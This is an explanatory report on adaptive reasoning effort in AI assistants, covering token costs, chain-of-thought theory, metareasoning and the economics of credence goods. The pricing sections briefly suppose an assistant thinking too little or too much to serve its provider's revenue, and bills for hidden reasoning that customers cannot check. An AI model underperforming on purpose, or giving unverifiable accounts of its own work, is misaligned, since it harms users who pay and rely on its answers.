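# Should AI assistants decide for themselves when to think longer before answering?

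## What it means for an assistant to slow down

An AI assistant built on a large language model can start its reply as soon as it has read a request, or it can first work through the problem in writing. This takes longer and costs more, but on some requests it makes a correct answer much more likely. With the first reasoning models, people made this choice when they picked a model. Several leading assistants now make it themselves for each request.

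Suppose a tenant pastes a six-page lease into a chat window and asks for the earliest date to move out without a penalty. The assistant can reply in about two seconds with a date taken from the notice clause. Or it can take a minute to see that the notice period runs only from the first of the following month, find a minimum term four pages later, work out both dates and give the later one. The same model, with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), can produce either reply. The difference is how much text it generates before the first word the tenant reads.

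### Reasoning tokens

Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, according to a rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*. A model generates tokens one at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning tokens are the ones it generates to work through a problem before its visible reply or between parts of it. A fast answer is a reply with very few or no reasoning tokens.

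A model generates reasoning tokens the same way it generates any other tokens. Many models mark where the reasoning starts and ends, but Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* calls these markers cosmetic, because they let the interface separate the reasoning from the answer and hide it, and a model trained without them would probably do about as well. Raschka also warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. In this field, it means that the model writes out intermediate steps, and doesn't imply that the model thinks like a human.

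Users often see little of this text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, doesn't show the raw reasoning in its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer summaries. All three charge for the full reasoning, however much of it they display. OpenAI says the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request.

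### Why more tokens can mean better answers

Nearly all current assistants run on transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). In one pass, a transformer can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, because a later layer cannot send its result back to an earlier one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts upper bounds on that limit for Google's Gemma 3 models, at 4,490 elementary operations in sequence for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. A model gets around the limit by writing tokens, because each token is produced from the last layer's result and enters the next pass at the first layer.

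Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input grows. They also proved that with T intermediate tokens and a modest increase in width, the transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can.

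They also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) splits easily into parallel work, and a single layer is enough for its simplest version. The other three tasks were composing a series of permutations, squaring a number over and over, and evaluating a logic circuit. Researchers believe each of these needs a long sequence of steps, each depending on the one before. Networks that used intermediate tokens succeeded at these three tasks once their depth passed a small threshold, while networks without them needed many layers or failed altogether.

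A few words of reasoning may not be enough. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain of reasoning that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a model can solve, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds more on sequential problems.

These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights, and training may not find those weights. They also give no reason to expect a gain on requests that don't involve a long series of steps. Google tells developers that thinking is unnecessary for simple classification and for retrieving facts, such as "Where was DeepMind founded?" It recommends a high thinking budget for competition mathematics and for writing a full web application. The tenant's question falls between these. It has perhaps half a dozen steps, and an error in any of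 them would make the date wrong.

Written reasoning also lets the model revise its work before it answers. Raschka describes how models trained only on whether their final answers were right learned to backtrack and correct their own mistakes. In a fast answer, the tenant reads the wrong date before the model can correct it.

### What it costs in seconds and in money

Two short formulas give the approximate cost of slowing down:

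waiting time = reasoning tokens ÷ tokens generated per second

price of the output = (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × price per token

*GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generates 54 tokens per second and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 generates 52. Both models came out in the summer of 2026 and already have successors. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens and $10 per million input tokens.

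Suppose the careful answer about the lease takes 3,000 reasoning tokens, or about 2,250 words, and the reply itself takes 100 tokens. At about 50 tokens per second, the reasoning takes 60 seconds and the reply 2. The reasoning costs 15 cents and the reply half a cent. Reading the lease, at perhaps 4,000 tokens, adds 4 cents either way. The total is therefore about 4.5 cents without the reasoning and 19.5 cents with it. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a much smaller OpenAI model at $1.20 per million output tokens, the same 3,000 reasoning tokens would cost about a third of a cent.

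The formula for waiting leaves out the time before the model produces anything. Artificial Analysis calculates total response time by adding the time until the first token arrives, the thinking time, and the time to write a 500-token answer. Only the thinking time depends directly on how much the model reasons. Customers can also shorten the wait without cutting the reasoning by paying for a fast mode, which OpenAI and Anthropic both sell. It generates tokens more quickly, at double the standard price on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

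Measured wait times vary widely. The table shows the time before the answer begins at five effort settings, which control how much a model reasons and acts on a request. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and *Claude Opus 5*. The score is GPT-6 Astra's result on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding and science.

| Effort setting | GPT-6 Astra: wait | GPT-6 Astra: score | Claude Opus 5: wait |
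|---|---|---|---|
| low | 3.07 s | 43 | 2.76 s |
| medium | 5.91 s | 52 | 5.64 s |
| high | 36.70 s | 55 | 9.33 s |
| xhigh | 96.50 s | 55 | 14.09 s |
| max | 200.35 s | 57 | 22.92 s |

At 50 tokens per second, a wait of 200 seconds corresponds to about 10,000 reasoning tokens, or 50 cents. The "max" setting takes more than three minutes on one model and 23 seconds on the other, so the labels don't indicate a fixed wait. The gain per second also varies between settings. On GPT-6 Astra, going from low to medium adds nine points to the score and less than three seconds to the wait, while going from high to xhigh adds a minute and no points.

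When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the company pays for the tokens and its customer waits for the answer. Developers can cap the tokens that a request may use, but OpenAI warns that a model can reach the cap while it is still reasoning, in which case the developer is charged and gets no visible reply. OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. On GPT-6 Astra, that many tokens would take over eight minutes to generate and cost $1.25.

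### Ways of slowing down

Reasoning before the reply is the simplest case, and the one that the formulas describe.

Assistants that use tools can also stop to reason in the middle of a task. An assistant might search for the tenancy law of the tenant's country, read the results, and reason again before deciding whether to search further. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, most of the reasoning usually happens in the first step after a new message from the user, and steps that only process a tool's result may involve none. Delays add up over such a task. GPT-6 Astra took 3.1 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 19.2 minutes at max. OpenAI suggests asking the model for a short visible preamble before the deeper reasoning, so that the user sees something early even though the answer arrives no sooner.

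The model can also use the extra time to check its work as it reasons, for example by recalculating the tenant's date a second way. Checking can happen outside the reasoning too. In majority voting, which Raschka also covers, software asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. Five attempts use about five times as much computation as one, but they take little longer if they run in parallel.

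The assistant can also ask the user a question. This takes a few dozen tokens, so by the formulas it uses very little compute, but the tenant has to read the question, find the answer and type it. The assistant may then learn something it could not work out by reasoning, for instance that the landlord agreed to a shorter notice period by email.

### Who makes the choice

Users can choose how much an assistant thinks with a switch or a menu. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, lets them pick an effort setting for each model. Raschka suspects that this menu just changes a line in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the conversation, because OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models work that way. Users can also ask in the message itself. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" for more thinking or "Answer directly without deliberating" for less,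 though it notes that the second phrase does not work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5.

Developers set the effort level through the API. OpenAI's settings run from none to max, although not every model supports them all. OpenAI recommends none for voice, quick lookups and classification, low for customer support, and xhigh for security reviews and long research tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 used about eight times as many output tokens at max as at low on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office work. Choosing an effort setting is separate from choosing a model, but Raschka points out that a smaller model at high effort can sometimes match a larger one at low effort.

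Most of these settings are guidance and don't guarantee a particular amount of reasoning. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models accept a token budget, up to 32,768 on the Pro version, but may use more or fewer tokens than the budget specifies. Software outside the model has to enforce a firm limit. With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, it can end the reasoning at a chosen length and make the model answer.

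A company can also use a router, a separate component that chooses a faster or slower model or mode for each request. Or it can let the model itself decide whether to reason about each request and for how long, which is called adaptive thinking. Anthropic describes Claude's thinking this way, and Google's Gemini models adjust their reasoning to the request by default.

The tenant may not notice any difference between the two arrangements, but they base the choice on different information. A router typically chooses a model before that model has done any work. It judges the lease question by its wording and length, and if it picks a small, fast model, the tenant gets a model that is worse at reading leases as well as less reasoning. Under adaptive thinking, the model that will answer also decides how much to reason, after it has processed the whole lease, and it can revise that decision as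 it goes. It may start working out what seemed a simple date, come across the minimum term and keep reasoning. If a model marks off its reasoning, the decision to begin probably amounts to whether it first generates the opening marker or the first word of the reply. The off switch in the Qwen3 models makes use of this. The software inserts an empty reasoning section at the start of the response, and the model continues with its answer.

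One practical advantage of a router is that its operator can log every decision and change the rule without retraining the model that answers. An adaptive model's rule is spread through its weights and nobody can read it directly, so developers have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Anthropic advises them to run a sample of their own traffic and count how often the model thinks.

In practice, several parties share the decision. The company sets a default effort level, which is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on most other Claude models. A developer may change that level, and a user may add a sentence asking for more or less thinking. Within those bounds, the model still decides how much to think about each request, and Claude may skip thinking even at max effort. This report uses "effort allocation" to mean how reasoning is distributed across requests, whoever or whatever decides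 it.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all say their models respond to the complexity of the task, and Anthropic adds whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. The first open question, which experiments can test, is whether a model can judge this before it has done the reasoning. The right amount of thought for the lease also depends on the tenant. One tenant may be idly wondering about a move next year, while another is about to send the landlord a notice and will owe two months' rent if the date is wrong. Both may type the same words, so the second question is whether an assistant can tell what its user wants when the user has not said. The third is whether people end up better off when the assistant chooses how long to think. This is hard to establish because a tenant who gets a quick, confident and wrong date has no reason to complain until the landlord replies.

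## When further thinking is worth its cost

According to a rule from decision theory, an assistant should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in the outcome is worth more than the delay. This is why the idly curious tenant and the tenant about to give notice need different amounts of thought from the assistant.

The rule is older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good called behaviour that takes into account the time and effort of reasoning "Type II rationality", and proposed in 1968 that a chess program should control its search that way. About twenty years later, AI researchers began to build programs based on the idea. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, weighed the benefit of more computation against the harm of acting on a partial result. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational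 Meta-Reasoning*, estimated the value of each search step to guide an Othello program. Researchers call the subject metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason.

### The value of a computation

In words, the rule is a subtraction:

value of thinking = expected outcome after thinking − expected outcome of answering now − cost of the delay

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a more exact version that goes back to Russell and Wefald. With slightly simplified notation, it is:

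VOC(c, b) = E[max<sub>a</sub> U(a | b′)] − max<sub>a</sub> U(a | b) − cost(c)

VOC stands for the value of computation. The other symbols mean the following:

- *c* is a possible piece of thinking, such as searching the rest of the lease for a minimum term.
- *b* is what the reasoner believes now, for example that the date in the notice clause is 80% likely to be right.
- *b′* is what it will believe after the computation. It can't know this in advance, so E takes the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
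- U(a | b) is the expected utility of an action *a*, meaning how good its outcome is likely to be, given the belief *b*. The max picks the best action available.
- cost(c) is the cost of the computation, usually in time or energy.

The reasoner should carry out the computation with the highest VOC. When no computation has a positive VOC, it should stop and act.

Because of the max, thinking has value only if it might change what the reasoner does. If every possible result of thinking would lead to the same answer, the first two terms cancel, leaving only the cost term.

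*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies this to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Untreated respiratory failure may lead to cardiac arrest, but using the ventilator when she isn't in respiratory failure may mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. The utilities of these outcomes determine a threshold probability of respiratory failure, above which the ventilator is the better choice.

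The program computes that probability gradually, by narrowing a range that in a typical run halved every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. Suppose the threshold is 30% and after 72 seconds the range runs from 45% to 70%. The program should then recommend the ventilator immediately, because no final figure could change the recommendation and the patient is getting worse. In sample runs, Horvitz and colleagues found that the range could settle the decision well before the calculation was complete.

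Chat assistants are a little different because a user may act differently on a confident answer than on a doubtful one. Even if further thinking only confirms the date, it can help a tenant who would otherwise pay a lawyer to check it.

### A worked case

When an answer is simply right or wrong and there is one option for thinking longer, the rule becomes:

think if (accuracy after thinking − accuracy of the fast answer) × stakes > seconds of thinking × price of time

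The stakes are how much worse off someone is if the answer is wrong, and the urgency is how much one more second of waiting hurts this user right now.

Suppose a fast answer is right 80% of the time, 40 seconds of thinking raises that to 95%, and time costs one cent a second, or $36 an hour. Thinking then costs $0.40 and lowers the chance of error by 15 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than $0.40 ÷ 0.15, or about $2.67.

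A wrong date might cause the curious tenant a dollar's worth of annoyance. Thinking longer is then worth 15 cents and costs 40, so the assistant should answer at once. If the other tenant pays $1,500 a month and could lose two months' rent, thinking longer is worth $450. That tenant should be willing to wait even if each second of waiting cost ten dollars.

The cost of further thinking also includes the price of the tokens. At 50 tokens per second, 40 seconds of reasoning uses 2,000 tokens, which cost 10 cents on GPT-6 Astra. Including this raises the break-even point from $2.67 to $3.33.

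The same calculation works without money. Dividing 40 seconds by 0.15 gives 267 seconds, so thinking longer is worthwhile if the user would rather lose about four and a half minutes than get a wrong answer. An assistant needs to know only how many seconds the user would give up to avoid the error, which is the ratio of the stakes to the value of the user's time.

### How long to go on

Most assistants can think for any length of time, so they have to choose when to stop. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) place the stopping point where the benefit of another second of thinking equals the loss from the added delay. After that point, the answer is still improving, but not by enough to justify the wait.

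In one of their models, an answer's value climbs steeply at first and then levels off:

value after t seconds = 1 − e<sup>−rt</sup>

Here 1 is the value of a complete solution, *r* is the rate of improvement, and *p* is the value lost per second of thinking. The best stopping time is ln(r/p)/r. For r = 0.1 and p = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds. Doubling *p* to 0.08 cuts it to 2.23 seconds, and if *p* is 0.1 or more, it is best not to start. If a complete solution is instead worth *S*, the best stopping time is ln(rS/p)/r, so doubling *S* adds the same 6.9 seconds that doubling *p* removes.

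Real models don't follow this curve exactly, but GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores level off in a similar way as the wait grows.

### Difficulty and gain

Difficulty affects the formula only through the accuracy gained by thinking longer, and a harder question doesn't always gain more. The rule therefore can't be simplified to "think harder about harder questions". The table applies it to five requests, using invented figures and assuming 40 seconds of thinking at a price of one cent a second.

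| Request | Fast accuracy | Accuracy after thinking | Cost of an error | Value of thinking, before its $0.40 cost | Think? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France, for a crossword | 99.9% | 99.9% | $1 | $0 | no |
| Whether a share will rise tomorrow | 50% | 50% | $1,000 | $0 | no |
| Lease date, idle curiosity | 80% | 95% | $1 | $0.15 | no |
| Lease date, before giving notice | 80% | 95% | $3,000 | $450 | yes |
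| Converting a medicine dose | 99% | 99.8% | $10,000 | $80 | yes |

Further thinking doesn't improve the answer to either the hardest question in the table, the share price, or the easiest, the capital of France. The dose conversion is also easy, and the fast answer is almost always right. It is still worth checking, because reducing the error rate by even 0.8 percentage points is worthwhile once an error costs more than $50. For the share price, the assistant might do better to say that it doesn't know.

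Spending tokens on a problem the model can't solve is worse when several problems share one budget, because those tokens can't be used on a problem it could have solved. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, study models that must work through a series of problems under a strict limit on total tokens. They train the model to predict how much reasoning a problem will take and to decide before starting whether it is worth attempting.

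*When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026) measures the difference between difficulty and the gain from further thinking on 5,000 mathematics problems. A fast model first gives a short answer. A controller then uses the question, the answer and signs of uncertainty, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words, to estimate how much a slow reasoning model would improve that answer. It subtracts the estimated cost and calls the slow model if the result is high enough.

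The controller called the slow model on 8.20% of the problems, and accuracy rose from 47.90% to 48.92%, a gain of 51 right answers. When He and Feng chose the same number of problems at random, accuracy fell to 46.76%, a loss of 57 right answers. They also chose the same number by where the fast model was least confident, which is a fair stand-in for difficulty. With the best confidence rule, accuracy rose to 48.22%, a gain of 16 right answers.

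Even the controller's choices were often wrong. In 27% of the cases it selected, or about 111 problems, slow reasoning replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Since the net gain was only 51, slow reasoning must also have replaced about 60 right answers with wrong ones. The 15 points in the worked case are also a net figure. The experiment overstates this risk for most assistants, though, because its slow model was separate from the fast one and evidently did worse on a typical problem. Still, it shows that the value of thinking longer depends on how well the slower process would handle the question, as well as on how uncertain the first answer is.

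### Looking one step ahead

To apply the formula exactly, a reasoner would have to consider every sequence of thoughts it might have and every point at which it might stop. Few problems are small enough for this to be practical. The usual shortcut is a one-step or "myopic" estimate, which values each computation as if it were the last.

Estimating the value of only the next step works when every further step adds less than the one before, but it fails when a single step can't change the answer and several together can. Suppose an assistant is choosing between two dates and gives the first an 80% chance of being right. It can recheck the lease, and each recheck independently points to the right date 75% of the time. If one recheck favours the second date, the first is still more likely, at 57%, so a single recheck has no value on its own, however high the stakes are. But if two rechecks both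 favour the second date, its probability rises to 69% and the assistant should switch. An assistant that rechecks up to twice, stopping after one if it supports the first date, is right 86% of the time instead of 80% and needs 1.35 rechecks on average. If each takes ten seconds at a cent a second, this plan is worthwhile when an error costs more than $2.16, but an assistant that valued only the next step would never start it.

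Written reasoning often helps little until there is enough of it to solve the problem. A half-finished date calculation is no use to the user, and theorems on transformers suggest that very short chains of reasoning add little on problems with many sequential steps.

Hay, Russell and colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that whenever a one-step estimate favours more computation, the best possible policy does too, so relying on that estimate can lead to stopping too early but never too late. They also proved that the average number of computations under the best policy can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the curious tenant, certainty would remove a 20% chance of a one-dollar error, so it is worth 20 cents, or 20 seconds of thinking, and no plan that takes 40 seconds on average can be worthwhile.

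That limit applies to the average, and a single run may go well beyond it. If the evidence for and against keeps cancelling out, the reasoner is back where it started and has as much reason to continue as before, however long it has already thought.

The practical loss from looking only one step ahead varies. Russell and Wefald called the assumption "untenable in general", but their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, found a larger loss on a small problem they could solve exactly. A program had to predict one of two outcomes, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Before answering, it could gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, giving up some of its score for each. A learned rule that combined the one-step value, the value of perfect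 information and the score given up for evidence did 20.3% better on average than the one-step rule, and never fell more than 5.19% below the optimum. In a separate analysis of the same problem, the one-step estimate matched the exact value of computation when each piece of evidence reduced the score by a large amount.

### Deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of further thinking also takes thought and time, which raises the question of whether the assistant should first work out if the estimate is worth making. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. You can pick an amount to save, or first choose a method for working it out, or first deliberate about which method to choose, and so on without end. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that people do stop at some point in daily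 life, and that the puzzle is to explain why stopping there is rational.

Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) gives a mathematical answer. If the regress continues through infinitely many levels and beyond, it arrives at a model that already contains all of the agent's options as the agent perceives them, including every way of refining those perceptions. The agent then takes the option that seems best. This shows that the theory is consistent, but it is little help to anyone with limited time. Thorstad objects that people with limited minds don't face problems like this. He adds that the effort needed to solve each higher level grows rapidly, while the benefits soon shrink.

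Horvitz and Breese assume that the analysis takes a small, fixed amount of time, 0.01 seconds in their example, and include it in the total. This doesn't change the best stopping time, but it can change whether the analysis is worth doing. In the urgent version of their example, where the best stopping time is 2.23 seconds, the whole process has a net value of only 0.02. If the analysis took more than about 0.27 seconds, it would be better to act at once.

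If a language model debated in writing whether to think longer, a hundred tokens of that debate would take two seconds, as long as the tenant's whole fast answer.

### Rules learned in advance

Doing most of the analysis beforehand keeps that cost small. Horvitz and colleagues already suggested working out control rules offline for cases where live analysis takes too long. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that human minds do much the same. They define the best mental shortcut as the one with the highest expected utility of its result minus the expected cost of the time and mental resources it uses. In their account, evolution, learning and development have mostly solved this problem in advance, leaving people with simple rules they can apply at once.

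Callaway and colleagues tested whether such a rule is still worth using once the time it takes is counted. In a simulated emergency, a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The manager loses 1 point for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit. The learned rule took a few milliseconds to choose the next city to simulate, and it led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly. It kept this advantage as long as running a simulation took much longer than choosing one. The difference is similar when an assistant decides to begin reasoning, since the decision may take a single token and the reasoning thousands.

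Language models can learn through training when to keep reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues based a reward on the value of computation, measured as how much a chain of reasoning raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. They sampled four chains for each question, kept those whose reward was above the average for that question, and trained the model on them. A small Llama model trained this way scored 50.1% using an average of 171 reasoning tokens, compared with 47.4% and 223 tokens when the same model was trained only on chains that led to correct answers.

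Any quick rule for deciding when to think longer will sometimes let a wrong answer through. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Avoiding every such mistake would require checking every answer, and most of those checks would be wasted. One quick wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that an assistant allocates its effort badly. Better evidence is how often it skips thinking that was needed, how often it thinks longer than it needs to, and how serious each mistake is.

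Rules also depend on the conditions under which they are learned. Lieder and Griffiths expect people's rules to be good only relative to their experience. They cite experiments on simple visual judgments in which people spent more time gathering evidence than it was worth. A model's rule similarly reflects the penalties and rewards that its developers put into training.

### What an assistant would have to know

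To apply the rule to a request, an assistant needs to estimate how much further thinking would help, how high the stakes are, and how much the extra time matters.

Benchmark scores can show only the gain from further thinking. Developers can run the same questions with and without reasoning, score both sets of answers against a key, and train a model to predict the difference in accuracy, which is how He and Feng trained their controller. The method is sound, though its predictions will be less reliable on requests unlike those in the benchmark.

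A benchmark usually counts every error the same, and nobody is waiting for the result. Rewards based on benchmarks have the same gaps. De Sabbata and colleagues penalize every token equally, regardless of who is waiting, and include no term for how much harm an error would do. He and Feng give correctness the same weight on every problem. Such training can teach a model that thinking longer adds 15 points on the lease question, but not which tenant is asking. The earlier researchers got that information from people. Horvitz wanted to use knowledge of the user's utility to set the trade-off, and the intensive-care program had a value for each outcome and each moment of delay. A chat assistant has to infer the stakes and urgency from the conversation or ask about them.

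If it can do neither, it has to choose one policy for everyone who types the question, and the high-stakes cases largely determine which policy is better on average. With the figures used here, thinking for 40 seconds every time is better if at least one in roughly 1,800 askers is about to give notice. The other 1,799 then wait 40 seconds for an answer they don't think was worth the time.

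## Arguments for and against letting the assistant choose

No one has all the information needed to decide when an assistant should think longer. The case for letting the assistant choose starts from the fact that the model is better placed to estimate how much more thinking would improve an answer. The case against starts from the user's knowledge of how much a mistake or a minute's wait would matter. The company that runs the model also has an interest, because extra reasoning either earns or costs it money.

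### The case for delegation

Users have to choose how much the assistant thinks before anyone has done the work that would show how much thinking was needed. A tenant asking about a lease, for example, may not know that a minimum term deep in the document changes the answer. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that people choose an effort level once, by intuition, and get no feedback on whether they needed that level.

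Most people never choose for themselves. Before OpenAI introduced a router in 2025, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users used its reasoning models, according to figures from its chief executive, Sam Altman, in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The router raised that share to 7%, and raised the share among Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. When almost everyone keeps the default, the company that set it has in effect made the same choice for every request. An assistant that reads each request before deciding has more information to base the choice on.

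The argument for letting the assistant choose is stronger for long tasks. Anthropic recommends adaptive thinking for them because the right amount of reasoning varies from step to step. In an example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, an agent looks for security flaws in a software project. It lists the project's outside packages, searches the code for a risky function and writes a report. Running the search takes little thought, but deciding whether a match is a real flaw may take a lot. A person controlling this by hand would have to watch the agent and adjust the setting before each step.

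However, the model may not know how hard the work is either. Sun and colleagues found that models choosing their own effort from a task description did not consistently do better than random allocation. That result counts against any choice made before the work begins, including a router's. It is weaker evidence against adaptive thinking, which can revise the choice along the way.

### The case against

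An assistant can't tell from a lease that the tenant has to post a notice in five minutes. An effort setting lets the user act on such facts without explaining them. For example, someone facing eviction can select "high" and keep the reason private.

Users also can't correct a choice they don't know about. A date the model checked twice looks the same as one it took from the first clause it found. Users who pick the setting themselves at least know what they picked. When OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users in December 2025, it said its aim was "to maximize choice", though Gizmodo read the change as cost-cutting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, most paying users now select a thinking level, from Instant up to Extra High on some plans.

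Developers also object that they can't easily build on behaviour they can't predict. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* acknowledges that a fixed thinking budget is useful for predictable delays and precise control of costs. Yet Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a developer tries to set one. Output limits are also harder to set, because a limit that suits a fast answer is often too small once Claude starts to think.

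Claude treated the old budgets as targets and could stop well short of them, but they did guarantee that it would think. Developers can still change the effort level during a conversation, but doing so can prevent the system from reusing its stored processing of the earlier text. In Anthropic's example, switching from medium to low meant that the system had to process 3,546 tokens again. On some models, a newer option for changing the effort of a single message avoids this.

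### A service the buyer can't judge

In economics, a credence good is one whose seller knows more than the buyer about what quality the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a mechanic's customer, who may not know whether a repair was necessary but might find out by inspecting the replaced part. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is also a credence good. Even when the answer is right, the user can't tell from it whether the model needed a minute to solve the problem. The closest equivalent to inspecting the part is rerunning the request at lower effort, which is rarely worthwhile. A single rerun would also be inconclusive, since a model can succeed once and fail the next time at the same setting.

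Sutter (2023) lists three ways for a seller to exploit such a buyer, and each has a counterpart here:

- Overtreatment is providing too much, such as a minute of reasoning about the capital of France.
- Undertreatment is providing too little, such as a two-second answer to the tenant who is about to give notice.
- Overcharging is billing for more than the seller provided, such as reasoning tokens that the model never generated.

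*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested what keeps expert sellers honest when they are people or language models. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it was worth 10 points. One treatment cost the expert 6 points and solved either problem, while the other cost 2 and solved only the small one. If every customer gets the right treatment, the average gain after costs is 6 points per customer. If nothing restrains the experts, in theory they will always use the cheap treatment, which halves the gain to 3.

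Making experts liable, so that they had to solve the problem, made the market more efficient, but letting customers verify which treatment they had received did not. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), which reports an earlier experiment with 936 participants, also found that liability had a crucial effect and verifiability at best a minor one. In that experiment, sellers' reputations mattered little, and competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

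Liability could require an AI provider to charge nothing for wrong answers or to pay for the damage they cause. This is feasible for code that has to pass a test, but much harder for legal advice that may prove wrong months later. It also doesn't stop the assistant from thinking longer than a question needs, because a liable provider has an incentive to allow it.

Erlei found another remedy that might transfer more easily to AI assistants. Some human experts let a language model act for them and chose its goal, such as their own profit or the total benefit to both sides. When customers could see that goal, these markets became very efficient even without liability. An AI provider could similarly publish how its training weighs accuracy against tokens and delay. But its customers would have to trust that this information was accurate, whereas customers in the experiment could rely on what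 they were shown.

### How the pricing turns the incentive

Providers that bill by the token earn more when their models reason for longer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a provider that can run its model in a low or a high mode and charges 25% more than its costs. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents.

| Mode | Accuracy | Cost to provider | Price | Value to user after paying | Profit |
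|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| High | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |

The only rival offers the user at most 38 cents of value, so the user stays whichever mode the provider chooses, and the provider quadruples its profit by choosing the high mode. The user then pays 94 cents more for an improvement worth 40 cents. If a rival offered 80 cents of value, the provider would have to return to the low mode. Close competition therefore helps when users can judge value, but they often can't with a credence good.

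Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that such markets settle on levels of computation that are not necessarily the best for users and providers combined. In their experiments with open models, the inefficiency reached 19%. They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality for each task. The winner's payment depends on how much more value it offers than the runner-up, so needless computation would reduce its profit. The auction requires a trustworthy estimate of quality, which is easier to get for mathematics than for lease advice.

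With a flat subscription, by contrast, the provider has an incentive to limit thinking. The careful answer about the lease uses 15 cents more in tokens at list price, and the provider earns nothing extra for it. A company that buys tokens to run its own flat-fee product has the same incentive. Providers short of computing capacity have another reason to economize. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) quotes a 2026 job posting in which Anthropic called itself compute-constrained and described its allocation choices as "only loosely tied to the user outcomes we ultimately care about".

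Sanabria's model shows why cutting effort may not save capacity. In one example, a weaker model takes 60 milliseconds per attempt and a stronger one takes 100, but the weaker model leaves users dissatisfied 60% of the time, and 80% of those users ask again. The average task then takes 1.92 attempts and 115 milliseconds, so the weaker model uses 15% more capacity than the stronger one, although it uses 42% less energy. The other dissatisfied users give up, and some cancel. These reactions give providers a reason not to let their assistants think too little, but only where users notice the failure.

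Subscription limits can also push users to let the assistant choose. OpenAI previously limited how often ChatGPT subscribers could select the Thinking model themselves, but did not count automatic switches to that model towards the limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell both subscriptions and tokens, so their financial interest in how long an assistant thinks is mixed. Even where an incentive exists, these models don't show that either company has trained an assistant to think too much or too little for money.

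### Hidden reasoning and verifiable bills

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample bill for 348 output tokens, 312 of which were thinking. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the thinking text, or shows only a summary if the developer asks for one, so customers cannot count the thinking tokens they pay for.

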